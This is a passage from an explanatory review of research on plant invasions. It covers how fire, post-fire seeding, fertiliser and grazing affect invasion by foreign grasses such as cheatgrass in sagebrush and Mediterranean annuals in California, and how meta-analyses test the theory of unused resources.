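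The result looks very different from the recovery Roundy and Chambers saw. The Nevada burns were at lower elevations than any of the experiment's main sagebrush sites, and their warmer, drier conditions favour cheatgrass over young shrubs. They were also real fires, after which sagebrush seed might have had to come from much farther away.

### When fire does not favour invaders

Evidence from other vegetation suggests that wildfire often favours foreign plants. Alba, Skálová and colleagues (2015), in the meta-analysis *Native and exotic plant species respond differently to wildfire and prescribed fire*, estimated average effects across many published studies. Foreign species responded positively to wildfire in arid shrublands, temperate forests and heathlands, and almost never responded negatively. Prescribed fires, which managers light deliberately, on average benefited the composition of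 native communities but did not greatly improve native plants' performance.

Differences in location, timing and weather may explain part of the contrast between wildfires and prescribed burns. Managers choose where and when to burn, often in milder weather, while wildfires tend to come when vegetation is driest. Alba and colleagues also found that responses varied greatly between sites and stressed the need for local assessments.

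In sagebrush, the condition of the perennial grasses explains part of that variation. *Prefire grazing by cattle increases postfire resistance to exotic annual grass* describes two studies in which burning Wyoming big sagebrush with a fairly intact layer of bunchgrasses, perennials that grow in tufts, did not lead to significant cheatgrass invasion. Another study found more invasion where the bunchgrasses were already degraded. But a fire that kills many bunchgrasses can open even a healthy site to invasion. More bunchgrasses may survive when there is less fuel to burn, for instance after moderate grazing.

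The spacing of surviving plants may matter as well as their number. The observational study *Conditions favoring Bromus tectorum dominance of endangered sagebrush steppe ecosystems* found less cheatgrass where gaps between bunchgrasses were few and small, which fits the theory. Intact crusts of organisms on the soil surface also limited cheatgrass.

Cold can also protect a burned site. *Early succession following prescribed fire* reports that sagebrush communities at higher, cooler and wetter elevations readily recover after fire. Fusco and colleagues suggest that the central Great Plains may also escape harm from invasive grasses, because the dominant native grasses there are adapted to fire.

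Fire can also reduce an established invader by destroying its seed. The meta-analysis *Fire season and drought influence fire effects on invasive grasses* (2025) examined whether managers could use this vulnerability and found that season and drought affect the outcome. For cheatgrass, any benefit is likely to be brief unless other plants occupy the ground before it multiplies again from its remaining seeds.

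### Sowing into burned ground

Land managers often sow perennial grasses and shrubs after a fire to fill the opening. Some bury the seed with a seed drill. On steep or rocky land, managers usually scatter it from aircraft. Sowing raises the propagule pressure of the plants they want, but those plants still have to germinate, survive and grow quickly enough to use the surplus resources.

In *Does Seeding After Wildfires in Rangelands Reduce Erosion or Invasive Species?*, Pyke, Wirth and Beyers (2013) found 13 studies, with 19 usable cases, that compared sown and unsown burned ground. Some were randomised experiments and others were observations of single locations. Sowing significantly reduced invasive plants in five cases (26%), made no significant difference in 13 (68%) and was followed by an increase in one (5%). Drilling seed into the soil reduced invasive plants significantly in 30% of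 cases, and scattering it from the air or by other means did so in 22%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In shrubland, sowing reduced invasive plants in two of 12 cases.

Older sowings appeared to work better. Invaders had declined in 15% of cases measured within three years of sowing and in 50% of those measured later, perhaps because perennial grasses need time to grow. However, only six cases were measured later, and two of the three successes were against musk thistle (*Carduus nutans*). In both of those studies, the same sowing did not reduce cheatgrass.

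In the list of cases, sowing reduced cheatgrass in three of the 14 that measured it as a named species, and all three used drills. This count may understate the benefit, because it treats a real reduction that a small study missed as no effect. In most of the cases without an effect, few of the sown plants established, which is another likely reason sowing failed.

Bennion, Anthony and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of post-fire seeding and herbicide treatment effectiveness*, reached a more favourable conclusion from a larger body of evidence. They combined 1,228 comparisons from 35 studies of burned sagebrush and averaged the effect sizes instead of counting significant results. Drilling in perennial grass seed and applying herbicide before the weeds emerged each reduced foreign annual grasses. Using both produced the largest increases in perennials. Herbicide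 reduces the invader's numbers and its uptake of resources, which gives the sown plants longer to establish.

Results varied greatly between studies around this average, and Bennion and colleagues found too little well-reported evidence to compare specific methods. Site conditions explain some of the failures. Knutson, Pyke and colleagues (2014), in *Long-term effects of seeding after wildfire on vegetation*, concluded that sowing alone is unlikely to meet managers' aims on lower, drier sites, which are also the most vulnerable to cheatgrass. They suggest controlling the invaders and sowing again when bad weather causes a failure.

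A recent trial near Reno, Nevada, shows how much one season's weather can matter. The Great Basin Fire Science Exchange's *Post-fire seeding in the Great Basin* describes sowing nine species in a warm, dry year (2021–2022) and a cold, wet one (2022–2023). Non-grassy herbs did best in the wet year at the high sowing rate, but the grasses and shrubs hardly germinated in either year. The researchers suspect that the commercial seed was poorly suited to the local climate or that there was too little rain. Sowing in several years spreads the risk of bad weather, although cheatgrass may already have established by the time of the later sowings.

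Even a successful sowing can harm other native plants. Roundy and Chambers cite burned juniper woodland where sagebrush covered about 30% of the ground eight years after sowing, compared with about 1% in unsown plots. Perennial grasses and annual herbs covered less ground where the sagebrush had established. The sown shrubs had taken up resources that other plants could have used, much as sagebrush seedlings did in the removal experiment.

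Planting nursery-grown seedlings instead of scattering seed avoids the risky germination stage. The Bureau of Land Management's *Restoration crews are racing against time* (2026) reports higher success with seedlings, but gives no rates. Seedlings take much more labour to grow and plant, so they may be more practical for creating patches of seed-producing shrubs than for covering an entire burn. The US Forest Service's *BIL Seeding Evaluation and Experimental Design Strategies (SEEDS) Partnership* plans at least six large, long-term experiments on new ways of sowing after fire.

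## Evidence from grazing and fertilised grasslands

A fire kills plants within hours, but grazing can continue for decades and fertilising can recur every year. Both have changed many of the world's grasslands, and foreign plants have heavily invaded a large number of these. In the theory of unused resources, fertiliser raises the supply of resources and grazing lowers plants' uptake of them. The effects of grazing are harder to interpret because the animals may eat invading plants as well as resident ones.

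### Fertiliser on poor soil

Serpentine soils are usually shallow, rocky and poor in nutrients. They also contain little calcium compared with magnesium, and high concentrations of toxic metals. In California, native wildflowers still dominate many patches of serpentine, while annual grasses from the Mediterranean have taken over the more fertile ground around them. Either the metals or the lack of nutrients could be keeping the grasses out. If the metals are the barrier, fertiliser should make little difference.

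In *Effects of soil resources on plant invasion and community structure* (1990), Huenneke and colleagues report that fertilising serpentine grassland can increase plant growth even when the soil remains short of calcium and rich in metals. The invaders produced more biomass and suppressed some native forbs (herbs that are not grasses), so the number of species fell. A shortage of nutrients had therefore been limiting the invaders' growth.

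This fits the prediction that a community is easier to invade after resource supply rises, but it does not show that the fertiliser went unused. Richer soil can also change which species wins, as when two other grasses outcompeted sheep's fescue in Grime and Mahmoud's experiment. Mediterranean grasses could likewise gain an advantage on fertilised serpentine because they compete better in rich soil.

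Removing the resident plants helps to separate these explanations. For *Abiotic and biotic resistance to grass invasion*, researchers sowed three European grasses into serpentine plots that received nitrogen, phosphorus, calcium, water, all of these together, or nothing. They removed the residents from some of the plots. Scarce resources and competition from residents both strongly affected the invaders' biomass and reproduction, so poor soil was only part of the protection. Fertiliser could also strengthen the competition if the residents absorbed most of it, as seems to have happened when extra nitrogen helped the native *Bidens* to shade its late-arriving relative.

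Experiments elsewhere have mostly found that nitrogen helps invaders. *Different Growth Responses of an Invasive Weed and a Native Crop* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2016) cites studies in which nitrogen sped up invasions in western US grasslands, in Mojave Desert shrublands and on serpentine soils. But it also cites the ecologist Susan Harrison, who found no relationship between soil nitrogen and the number of invasive species in a grazed Californian grassland.

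Harrison's result is weak evidence against the theory, although Lu and colleagues present it as contrary. The theory concerns surplus resources rather than fertility, and a survey of soil nitrogen does not show how much nitrogen plants leave unused or whether the supply has recently changed. The number of invasive species is also a poor guide to how much ground they cover, since a single grass species can fill a whole field.

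Foreign plant cover was more closely correlated with soil fertility at the Sedgwick Reserve, in the hills north of Santa Barbara. *Competition, seed limitation, disturbance, and reestablishment of California native annual forbs* (Seabloom, Borer and colleagues, 2003) compared vegetation one metre and ten metres from the edges of serpentine outcrops. Where the soil was more fertile, there were fewer native species (a correlation of −0.81) and foreign plants tended to cover more ground (0.70, *P* = 0.051). Each correlation rests on only eight points. The fertility index also included the weight of the vegetation, so a dense stand of foreign grass would itself have raised the fertility score.

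Some invaders also do well without surplus resources. Lu and colleagues describe work by Funk and Peter in resource-poor environments in Hawaii Volcanoes National Park, where invasive plants often used resources more efficiently than natives over short periods and about as efficiently over the lifespan of a leaf. An invader that needs as little as the residents can persist on poor soil, but this does not explain how it became established among them.

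### One experiment at many sites

The Nutrient Network is a group of ecologists who apply the same treatments to grasslands around the world, so their results are easier to compare than those of separate studies. In *Plant species' origin predicts dominance and response to nutrient enrichment and herbivores*, Seabloom, Borer and colleagues (2015) used the network's sites to compare native and foreign plants. At 34 sites they gave plots fertiliser, a fence to keep out vertebrate herbivores, both or neither. The fertiliser contained nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium and trace nutrients. At 37 sites they left the plots unfenced and added the nutrients separately and in every combination.

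The table gives the average results of the experiment with fences, compared with untreated plots.

| | Fertiliser | Fences |
|---|---|---|
| Number of native species | fell by an extra 0.5 a year | no significant overall effect |
| Native cover | no significant effect | rose by 1.6% a year |
| Number of foreign species | no significant effect | no significant overall effect |
| Foreign cover | rose by 3.5% a year | no significant effect |

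On average, neither native nor foreign plants changed in abundance in the untreated plots, so the foreign plants increased because of the fertiliser, not because an invasion was already under way.

Fertiliser increased the foreign share of the species without increasing the number of foreign species, because the number of native species fell. Suppose a plot starts with 16 native and 4 foreign species and loses one native species every two years. After four years it has 14 native species and the same 4 foreign ones, so the foreign share has risen from 20% to 22%.

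This weakens the experiment as a test of invasibility. Most of the gain in cover probably came from foreign species that were already growing at the sites. In the theory's terms, they were residents that used the extra nutrients better than their neighbours did. The unfenced experiment provides somewhat better evidence of entry, because nitrogen alone raised the number of foreign species. Adding phosphorus as well counteracted that effect. Phosphorus also reduced native cover.

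The effects of fertiliser did not detectably depend on how much nitrogen and phosphorus the soil already contained. This fits the theory, but the researchers had only a few dozen very different sites and could have missed a moderate relationship.

Fertiliser tends to favour annuals and grasses, so the foreign plants may have gained because of how they grow rather than because they are foreign. Of the foreign species in the survey, 56% were annuals and 31% were grasses, compared with 21% and 19% of the native species. Pearson and colleagues made a similar argument about disturbed ground in Montana.

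Seabloom and colleagues also surveyed 64 grasslands in 13 countries. Of the 193 foreign species, 8.8% covered at least 80% of the surveyed area somewhere in these grasslands, compared with 1.5% of the 1,305 native species. The foreign dominants with data from both their home and new ranges were also abundant at home, so moving to a new continent does not seem to have given them their ability to dominate. Many invasive grassland plants have long lived alongside farming, which combines rich soil with heavy grazing.

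The foreign plants may have gained ground each year because fertiliser kept leaving surplus nutrients, or because it had given them a lasting competitive advantage. If the surplus explains the gains, they should slow once the resident plants have increased enough to use the extra nutrients. If the foreign plants now compete better, the gains should continue for as long as the soil stays rich. Average rates over several years cannot distinguish between these explanations, but measuring the nutrients left in the soil each season could, particularly if the comparison included plots where fertilising had stopped.

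Foreign grasses do not always outcompete native ones on rich soil. In an experiment described in a grant summary on Grantome, researchers created native and foreign grasslands with different levels of nitrogen. At low nitrogen, the native perennial *Nassella pulchra* dominated whether it was invading native or foreign vegetation. At high nitrogen, the foreign annuals were not consistently better competitors, and *Nassella* outcompeted one of them, soft brome (*Bromus hordeaceus*), across a wide range of conditions. So some of the foreign plants' success on fertile ground needs another explanation, such as timing, seed supply or grazing.

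*Forb diversity globally is harmed by nutrient enrichment but can be rescued* reports a more recent experiment at 94 sites on six continents. Nutrients, particularly nitrogen, reduced the cover of forbs and the number of forb species, but heavy grazing by large mammals could offset these losses. The researchers had expected weaker effects in dry climates, where a shortage of water limits competition from grasses, but found no sign of this. The experiment isn't direct evidence about foreign plants, because it covered forbs of any origin. It does suggest that extra nutrients can make it harder for small plants to establish in a grassland and easier for larger ones, and that animals can reverse this by eating the plants that shade the rest.

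### Animals that eat residents and newcomers

Davis and colleagues predicted that communities would become easier to invade when grazing animals entered them, particularly where nutrients were plentiful. A plant that has lost most of its leaves takes up less water and nitrogen and casts less shade. But the animals may also eat seedlings of the invader. A simple equation shows how these effects combine:

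*g* = *cS* − *m* − *h*

Here *g* is the newcomers' weekly growth rate, *S* is the amount of unused resources, *c* is the growth that each unused unit supports, *m* is the loss to ordinary deaths, and *h* is the loss to grazing animals.

In the meadow whose plants use 95 of 100 units of nitrogen, newcomers decline by 5% a week without cattle if each unused unit adds 1% to their weekly growth and ordinary deaths remove 10%. If cattle reduce the residents' uptake to 75 units, 25 go unused, and newcomers that the cattle don't eat grow by 15% a week. If the cattle also eat 15% of the newcomers each week, the newcomers' numbers stay level. At 20%, the newcomers decline by 5% a week, as they did without cattle, and above that they decline faster.

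Nutrients should also matter under the same equation. In a meadow with twice the supply and twice the uptake, cattle that reduce uptake by the same proportion release 40 units instead of 20. Newcomers could then lose twice as much to the cattle without a net loss.

Where herbivores come from seems to affect which plants they harm most. Seabloom (2009) cites Parker, Burkepile and Hay for the general finding that foreign herbivores affect native plants more strongly than they affect foreign plants. Native herbivores can help or suppress foreign plants, and Seabloom cites the same work as evidence of suppression.

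St. Clair, O'Connor and colleagues found in *Biotic resistance and disturbance* that burning a desert shrubland and keeping native rodents out turned it into an annual grassland dominated by cheatgrass. Where rodents could still reach the burned plots, they held the invasion back. Fire can leave a surplus with or without rodents, so the surplus alone probably does not fully explain the difference. In the equation, the rodents raised *h* enough to outweigh the fire's effect on *S*.

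Cattle had the opposite effect in California. In *California annual grass invaders*, HilleRisLambers, Yelenik and colleagues (2010) examined whether Mediterranean grasses had displaced native annuals because they competed better or because they coped better with livestock. They call the invader a "driver" of change in the first case and a "passenger" in the second. Earlier studies had mostly compared the invaders with native perennial grasses, which generally suffer more from grazing than annuals do, so it remained unclear why the foreign annuals had spread when the native annuals had not.

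The researchers cleared five areas of a cattle pasture in the Santa Ynez Valley with herbicide and a harrow, and fenced half of each. In each half they sowed five native annuals and six Mediterranean ones in separate plots, and all eleven together in another. Cattle arrived in late winter, a month or two after the seeds had germinated. The grazed plots ended with 47 grams of dry plant matter per square metre, compared with 281 grams in the fenced ones. Grazing this heavy is at the high end of what advisers now recommend in California, but is probably similar to the grazing when the invaders first spread.

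To compare competitive ability, the researchers measured how much nitrogen, phosphorus, water and light each species left unused when it grew alone without cattle. Ecologists call this amount *R\** ("R-star"). A species with a low *R\** can survive on what others leave and deplete resources until its competitors run short. On average, native and foreign species did not differ significantly in *R\** for any of the four resources. *R\** does seem to reflect competitive ability, because species with lower values for nitrogen and light were more abundant in the fenced mixtures.

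Grazing reduced the native species more than the foreign ones. When the reductions are averaged on the logarithmic scale that the researchers used, the native species growing alone lost about 90% of their biomass and 99% of their seed production, while the foreign species lost about 79% and 96%. A typical foreign species kept more than five times as large a share of its seed as a typical native. Among annuals, that difference could quickly change a grassland.

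Natives made up 59% of the biomass and 55% of the seed by weight in the fenced mixtures, but 24.5% and about 10% in the grazed mixtures. One native, *Clarkia purpurea*, accounted for more than half of the native biomass in the fenced mixtures and also lost the most to grazing when grown alone, so the average result for biomass depends heavily on this species. The result for seed holds more broadly across species, since every foreign species produced more seed than any native in the grazed mixtures.

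HilleRisLambers and colleagues conclude that the Mediterranean grasses were mostly passengers. This explains the grasses' dominance better than it supports the idea of a surplus. All the species started together on cleared ground, so none had to enter an established community. Grazing also reduced the foreign plants' biomass, but it reduced the natives' more, leaving the foreign plants with a larger share of a much smaller total. If the mixtures contained as much plant matter as the average plots, the foreign species fell from about 115 grams per square metre to 35, while the natives fell from about 166 to 11.

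Neither a species' losses to grazing when it grew alone nor its *R\** predicted how abundant it would be in the grazed mixtures. Grazing must therefore have changed how the plants competed, perhaps by letting more light reach species that the others would have shaded. The cattle may also have preferred the natives' flowering stems to the spikier seedheads of the grasses. The experiment cannot show whether the cattle ate more of the natives or the natives recovered less well.

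The difference may be due to the plants' histories of grazing. The Mediterranean grasses had lived with dense herds of livestock for more than 6,000 years before they reached California. The Californian plants had experienced little persistent grazing since many large mammals died out over 10,000 years ago, although elk and pronghorn still browsed on them. The difference could also be due to the plants' form, because the invaders in the experiment were all grasses and most native annuals are forbs.

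HilleRisLambers and colleagues cite two cases elsewhere in California, on serpentine outcrops and in seasonal wetlands, where invaders became more abundant after grazing stopped. The native plants there are short, so cattle probably help them by keeping the foreign grasses low. Cattle can therefore hold back an invader in one place and favour it a few kilometres away, depending on the height of the natives and how well they tolerate grazing.

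Grazing could also have opposing effects in sagebrush country. Heavy grazing would widen the gaps between bunchgrasses, giving cheatgrass more room to invade, while moderate grazing may help the bunchgrasses survive a fire. The effect of moderate grazing on invasion would then depend on whether a fire comes.

The Nutrient Network tested the effect of grazing more broadly by fencing animals out of grasslands. If grazing generally opened grasslands to invaders, the fences should have reduced the foreign plants. Native cover rose behind the fences, but neither foreign cover nor the number of foreign species changed significantly overall. If the prediction about grazing on nutrient-rich ground were right, the fences should also have changed the effect of fertiliser, but the researchers reported no significant sign of this.

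The averages hide differences between sites. The number of foreign species fell where fences led to more plant growth, while native species declined where fences reduced the light at ground level. This suggests that herbivores make room for foreign species where they keep the vegetation sparse. At one point the paper's discussion states the opposite, that herbivores reduce the number of foreign species where they reduce biomass, but this does not match its reported results. The sites had different animals at different densities, so a single average could easily combine places where grazing helped invaders with places where it hurt them.

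The prediction about grazing therefore holds only for animals that eat enough of the resident plants to leave surplus resources and spare enough of the newcomers to use them. It fails for the rodents, and for cattle where the native plants are short and the invaders are tall.

### Why the foreign annuals stayed in California

Foreign annuals dominate nearly all of California's original 9.2 million hectares of grassland. They were dominant by the mid-nineteenth century, so early that ecologists disagree about what they replaced. More recent research suggests a mixture of perennial grasses, annual forbs and shrubs, while the usual view is that perennial bunchgrasses covered the land. According to HilleRisLambers and colleagues, the invaders often remain dominant after grazing ends, and natives may recover little even after decades.

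The foreign annuals may persist because they are stronger competitors, or because almost no native seeds arrive. If they are stronger competitors, they would have won eventually even without cattle, and natives would fail wherever the annuals were present. Ecologists can test this by sowing native seed among the foreign annuals, which makes the natives the invaders.

*Invasion, competitive dominance, and resource use* (2003) describes a test of this kind with native perennials in southern California. The researchers added seed to grassland of foreign annuals under different levels of nitrogen, water and disturbance, and the natives established across the whole range. Once established, they greatly reduced the number of annuals and the amount of seed the annuals produced. The native perennials also needed less water from deep soil, less nitrate and less light, so in principle they could reduce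 these resources below the level the annuals required.

The paper concludes that the foreign annuals are not superior competitors. They may dominate because earlier disturbance removed the natives, which are now extremely rare and spread their seed poorly. If so, the opening closed long ago, and the invaders have stayed dominant mainly because few competitors arrive.

The experiment on native forbs at Sedgwick separated the effects of seed supply and disturbance more directly. Cattle had grazed the land more or less continuously from at least the late 1800s until 1996. In 1997, Seabloom and colleagues set up 48 one-square-metre plots around the serpentine outcrops. They mowed some, mowed and burned others, and left the rest alone, then repeated the mowing and burning in 1998. In half of the plots they sowed two small annuals from the outcrops, *Plantago erecta* and *Lasthenia californica*.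 They estimated that each sown plot received about 131 *Plantago* seeds and 34 *Lasthenia* seeds capable of germinating.

Mowing and burning had no effect on the abundance or number of native species in unsown plots. A single sowing increased native forbs even among dense non-native plants, and in most cases the increase was still detectable after four years. The disturbance created space, but there was hardly any native seed to fill it. When so few seeds arrive, even a long opening is likely to close before a new species establishes.

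Most of the plants at the site are annuals, which helps explain how sown natives could enter even undisturbed vegetation. The winter rains start a new generation each year, and few seeds remain in the soil from earlier years. Every autumn therefore brings something like a small opening, in which established plants have much less of a head start than they would in perennial turf. If seedlings of all species compete equally well, each species' share of the ground will roughly match its share of the seed.

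Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 seeds on a patch of ground are native. The natives will get about 1% of the places to grow, and if every plant produces the same amount of seed, they will again produce about 1% of the seed the following year. Sowing another 1,000 native seeds raises their share to 1,100 out of 11,000, or 10%, and on average it stays there. In both cases the foreign plants remain dominant because they were more numerous the year before, even though they have no competitive advantage.

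*Invasion by Non-Native Annual Grasses* cites a series of experiments and restoration projects in which native perennial grasses established poorly from seed among foreign annuals, and mentions the 2003 seed-addition work as an exception. The annuals grow faster, shade the native seedlings and keep their roots too short for the seedlings to survive the summer drought. Perennials are therefore limited by more than a shortage of seed.

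The conflict is smaller if competitive ability depends on a plant's age. An adult bunchgrass with deep roots can use water that annuals cannot reach, while its seedlings must compete with them in the top few centimetres of soil. Native perennials could then be strong competitors once established but have great difficulty establishing, which would be a priority effect.

Mordecai's *Controls over native perennial grass exclusion and persistence in California grasslands* used a population model based on several field experiments to examine whether foreign annual grasses would eventually drive out the native perennials, whether the two groups would coexist, or whether the winner would depend on which was there first. In the model, the annuals persisted once introduced, with little uncertainty. The perennials died out on average, but coexistence was also within the most likely range of results.

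The annuals are therefore more secure in the model than the 2003 seed-addition experiments might suggest. Sown perennials could greatly reduce the annuals without eliminating them. HilleRisLambers and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about native annuals. They expected that lighter grazing could eventually more than double native abundance in the pasture they studied, but thought the foreign species were unlikely to disappear because they competed for resources as well as the natives did.

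Davis and colleagues suggested that the fluctuations that let an invader in might also keep it there. Continued grazing can keep foreign annuals in a pasture where it favours them, but it cannot explain why they remained on land where grazing ended long ago. The large supply of foreign seed and the slow return of the natives explain this better, and neither requires further disturbance.

Slow population growth also makes it hard to tell a lasting invasion from a very long recovery. Suppose 90% of adult native bunchgrasses survive each year and each adult produces an average of 0.05 new adults. The population then shrinks by 5% a year and halves in about 14 years. If survival rises to 96%, the population grows by 1% a year and takes about 70 years to double. A field could look much the same for decades whether the native grasses were recovering or dying out.

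For the population to grow by the same 1% without better survival, each adult would have to produce 0.11 new adults a year, more than twice as many as before. These numbers are invented, but Mordecai also found that the growth of native bunchgrass populations depended strongly on adult survival. Helping adult plants survive is likely to work better than cutting the annuals' seed production or helping more native seedlings establish. Adult survival through the dry summer is also one of the largest uncertainties in the model's prediction for the natives.

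## What syntheses of many studies show

A result from one pasture or burned hillside depends on the weather, the animals and which seeds happen to arrive. To find general patterns, ecologists pool results from many places. In a meta-analysis, they put the results of separate studies on a common scale, average them, and look for features of the studies associated with larger or smaller effects.

### Disturbance across many sites

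Jauni, Gripenberg and Ramula (2015), in *Non-native plant species benefit from disturbance*, combined comparisons of disturbed and undisturbed sites and found that, on average, foreign plants were more diverse and more abundant at the disturbed ones. Native plants showed no difference. Grazing and human activity had larger effects than other kinds of disturbance. The average response to wildfire in several types of vegetation shows a similar contrast between foreign and native plants, as does the Nutrient Network's result for fertiliser.

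Native colonists may still benefit from a gap as much as foreign ones. The native plants at a site include both the residents that a disturbance kills and the species that move in afterwards. If a fire destroys native shrubs that covered 40% of the ground, and native annuals then spread over the same area, total native cover stays the same. Foreign plants at a lightly invaded site have little cover to begin with, so their average change reflects mostly gains.

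Jauni and colleagues also say that the benefit holds at least for foreign plants already present in the community. Part of the benefit may therefore be growth of established plants, which is weaker evidence about how easily newcomers enter. The size of the effect varied with habitat, study length and whether researchers imposed the disturbance or only observed it. These features tended to occur with particular kinds of disturbance, so the meta-analysis cannot cleanly separate their effects.

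Disturbance can favour invaders on average and still predict invasion very poorly. In *Invasions* (2012), Moles, Flores-Moreno and colleagues listed the link between disturbance and invasion among ideas that biologists had widely accepted without appropriate testing, or despite equivocal results. They used data from 200 sites worldwide to compare how well disturbance itself and a change in the disturbance regime predicted introduced plants' share of plant cover or species. A disturbance regime is the kind, frequency and severity of disturbance that a place usually experiences. A savannah that used to burn every few years and no longer burns has little disturbance but a greatly changed regime.

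A change in the disturbance regime predicted invasion significantly better than disturbance itself, explaining about twice as much of the variation. But neither explained more than 7%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.26. Moles and colleagues conclude that disturbance is a weak predictor of invasion and that ecologists need to consider several features of a site together.

Unused resources plausibly explain why invaders benefit from a changed disturbance regime. Residents that have lived with regular fires or floods may recover from them quickly, while an unfamiliar disturbance leaves resources unused for longer. This does not explain the savannah that stopped burning, where nothing has killed the residents. If invaders increase there, it is more likely because the lack of fire has changed which plants compete best.

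Disturbance appears much more powerful in field experiments. For instance, burning sagebrush plots and removing their perennials increased cheatgrass biomass and seed production 10- to 30-fold. Seed supply could explain much of the gap between such results and the 7%. Suppose half of all sites have bare patches, which raise a newcomer's chance of establishing from 5% to 50% if its seed arrives. If researchers sow every site, the patches explain about 25% of the variation in establishment. If seed reaches only one site in ten, the chances fall to 0.5% and 5%, and the patches explain about 2% of the variation, even though they still increase the chance of establishment tenfold.

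Timing weakens the relationship further. A survey records the vegetation on one date, and an opening that lasted a few weeks may have closed years earlier. Sites across the world also differ in climate, soil and history, which an experiment in a single field holds roughly constant. The low figure is therefore compatible with large effects of disturbance in particular places, but it is evidence against using a record of disturbance alone to predict where invaders will be common.

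### When the evidence assumes the answer

Disturbance is an indirect measure of unused resources, so a synthesis of studies on resources themselves should test the theory better. In *Assessing vulnerability and resistance to plant invasions*, Ibáñez, Liu and colleagues (2021) collected 506 observations of more than 140 invasive species from 214 publications. They sorted the reasons given for invasion into six groups: disturbance, increases in resources, decreases in resources, weak competition from natives, a lack of natural enemies, and differences in seed supply. Disturbance accounted for 40.5% of the observations.

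Each observation compared a heavily invaded and a lightly invaded example of the same plant community. The effect size was

(performance at high invasion − performance at low invasion) / average performance

If an invader covers 30% of the ground in one place and 10% in the other, its effect size is 20/20, or 1. Invaders had large effect sizes both where resources had increased and where resources had decreased, which Ibáñez and colleagues relate to the theory of fluctuating resources.

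However, the invaders' results are a poor test of that theory. "High" and "low" describe the invader's own success, so its effect size is always positive, as the paper points out. If two meadows have identical resources and an invader happens to cover 22% of one and 18% of the other, the effect size is 0.2, and it would still be 0.2 if the percentages were reversed. An average of many such pairs would be positive even if resources made no difference. The category "increase in resources" is also based on explanations given by the original researchers, some of whom may have started from the theory.

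The direction of the results for native plants isn't built in this way, but only 189 of the observations (37%) included natives. Natives declined significantly when the proposed cause was seed supply or weak competition from natives. In the other groups, their response was neutral or positive. Invaders outperformed natives where light or nutrients had increased and, in a few cases, where water had decreased. No observation showed how natives responded to extra water, so the synthesis cannot show whether the results of the watering experiments are typical.

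A separate analysis of disturbance avoids the problem by subtracting performance without disturbance from performance with it, so the result can be negative. Responses varied widely and tended to be positive for both invaders and natives. The original comparison of high and low invasion had found that invaders clearly outperformed natives only when people caused the disturbance, for example through pollution or trampling. Natives fared badly under disturbance in wetlands but not in other vegetation. In 16% of the records, invaders were more dominant without disturbance.

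Another difficulty for the theory is that invaders might gain from both increases and decreases in supply. Suppose that residents use 95 of 100 units of water, and a drought cuts the supply to 80. If they reduce their uptake to 76, only 4 units go unused and the community becomes slightly harder to invade. If the drought kills many of them and uptake falls to 60, the surplus rises to 20. The theory allows for both outcomes, so an ecologist who knows only that a drought occurred and whether an invasion followed can explain either result afterwards. Testing the theory requires measuring the surplus, or at least the uptake.

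Because direct measurement is difficult, Pearson and colleagues proposed plant cover as a proxy. They built a statistical model of how many sown plants established and scored it on predictive power, with a penalty for each extra variable. Leaving out native cover worsened the score by 49 points, compared with 7 for soil nitrate and 3 for the number of native species.

A dense stand of grass absorbs nitrate, but it also casts shade, covers bare soil and can shelter animals that eat seeds, so a link between low cover and successful invasion fits almost any account in which residents keep newcomers out. The researchers also estimated cover in the same season they counted the seedlings, by which time newcomers could have begun to suppress the natives. This timing matters little in the first year, when the newcomers are small, but it matters more for the four-year recovery of native cover in unsown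 plots. Natives in Montana may have recovered slowly because foreign plants had taken the space, which would make slow recovery partly a result of invasion as well as a cause.

Researchers can avoid this circularity by setting the resource surplus themselves, as in the bacterial experiment in *Disentangling the mechanisms underpinning disturbance-mediated invasion*, or by measuring it separately from the invasion, as in the experiments on pond plankton and leaf bacteria. Few of the field studies in large syntheses include such a measurement.

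### Why foreign plants gain more

An ecologist who could measure surplus resources perfectly would still know only how open a place is, and many kinds of newcomer can use an opening. This is why the theory could explain the results in the plots that Pearson and colleagues sowed, but not the gains that foreign plants made on unsown ground in Montana.

They suggest two possible explanations besides the larger share of annuals among the foreign species. Foreign plants may have stronger versions of the traits that suit disturbed ground, or people may have spread more of their seed. An example shows how much the share of annuals could explain. Suppose a field is surrounded by 100 foreign species, 70 of them annuals, and 100 native species, 40 of them annuals. If a patch of dug soil admits any annual and nothing else, 64% of the species able to enter are foreign, although being foreign gives none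 of them an advantage.

A difference in traits also has some support, since foreign annuals in Montana responded more strongly than native annuals even when the researchers allowed for the number of species. Seed supply is harder to rule out because nobody measured how much seed fell on the unsown plots. The plots were in lightly invaded places, but wider surveys found that foreign plants made up 27% of plant cover in Montana, compared with 2% in La Pampa, so more foreign seed could well have reached the Montana plots.

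A follow-up experiment added grasslands in Turkey, where the sown species are native. Dean Pearson writes on the Journal of Ecology Blog that the team dug plots in all three countries and sowed 34 species, each at a constant density. Digging greatly increased the number of seedlings in every country, so these plants benefited from disturbed soil even where they were native. Annuals and biennials made up a much larger share of the Turkish species pool than of the native species in Montana and La Pampa. Their share was higher still among the foreign species that had reached those two regions, which suggests that introduction favours such plants.

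This evidence narrows the disagreement with Davis and colleagues, who held that foreign and native plants colonize in the same way. A foreign annual and a native annual may enter a gap for the same reason, but the foreign flora contains more annuals because of where it came from and how it travelled. The Montana comparison suggests that foreign annuals are also better at entering gaps, though this is less certain.

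### Drivers and passengers

Most heavily invaded places have also lost habitat, changed owners or stopped burning. If those changes harm native plants and suit foreign ones, foreign plants will be common wherever natives are scarce, even if neither affects the other. The Mediterranean grasses in the grazed Californian pasture were mostly passengers, meaning that they spread because of such changes and did not cause the natives' decline.

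MacDougall and Turkington (2005), in *Are invasive species the drivers or passengers of change in degraded ecosystems?*, tested the idea by removing the invaders from a savannah of Garry oak (*Quercus garryana*), a habitat of southwestern Canada and the northwestern United States. In a commentary on the experiment, Didham and four co-authors (2005) report that only 1–5% of the original habitat survives and that people have long suppressed its fires. Foreign plants make up 80–90% of the biomass, and two perennial grasses, *Poa pratensis* and *Dactylis glomerata*, cover 50–80% of the ground.

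For three years the researchers mowed the two grasses in some plots and weeded them out, roots and all, in others. Native plants should have recovered if the grasses were driving the change, but removal should have made little difference if the grasses were passengers. Total plant growth fell, and non-grassy perennials gradually replaced the grasses. Most of the increase came from native plants already in the plots, and very few new perennials, native or introduced, appeared. Of the 79 species, 36 declined or did not respond.

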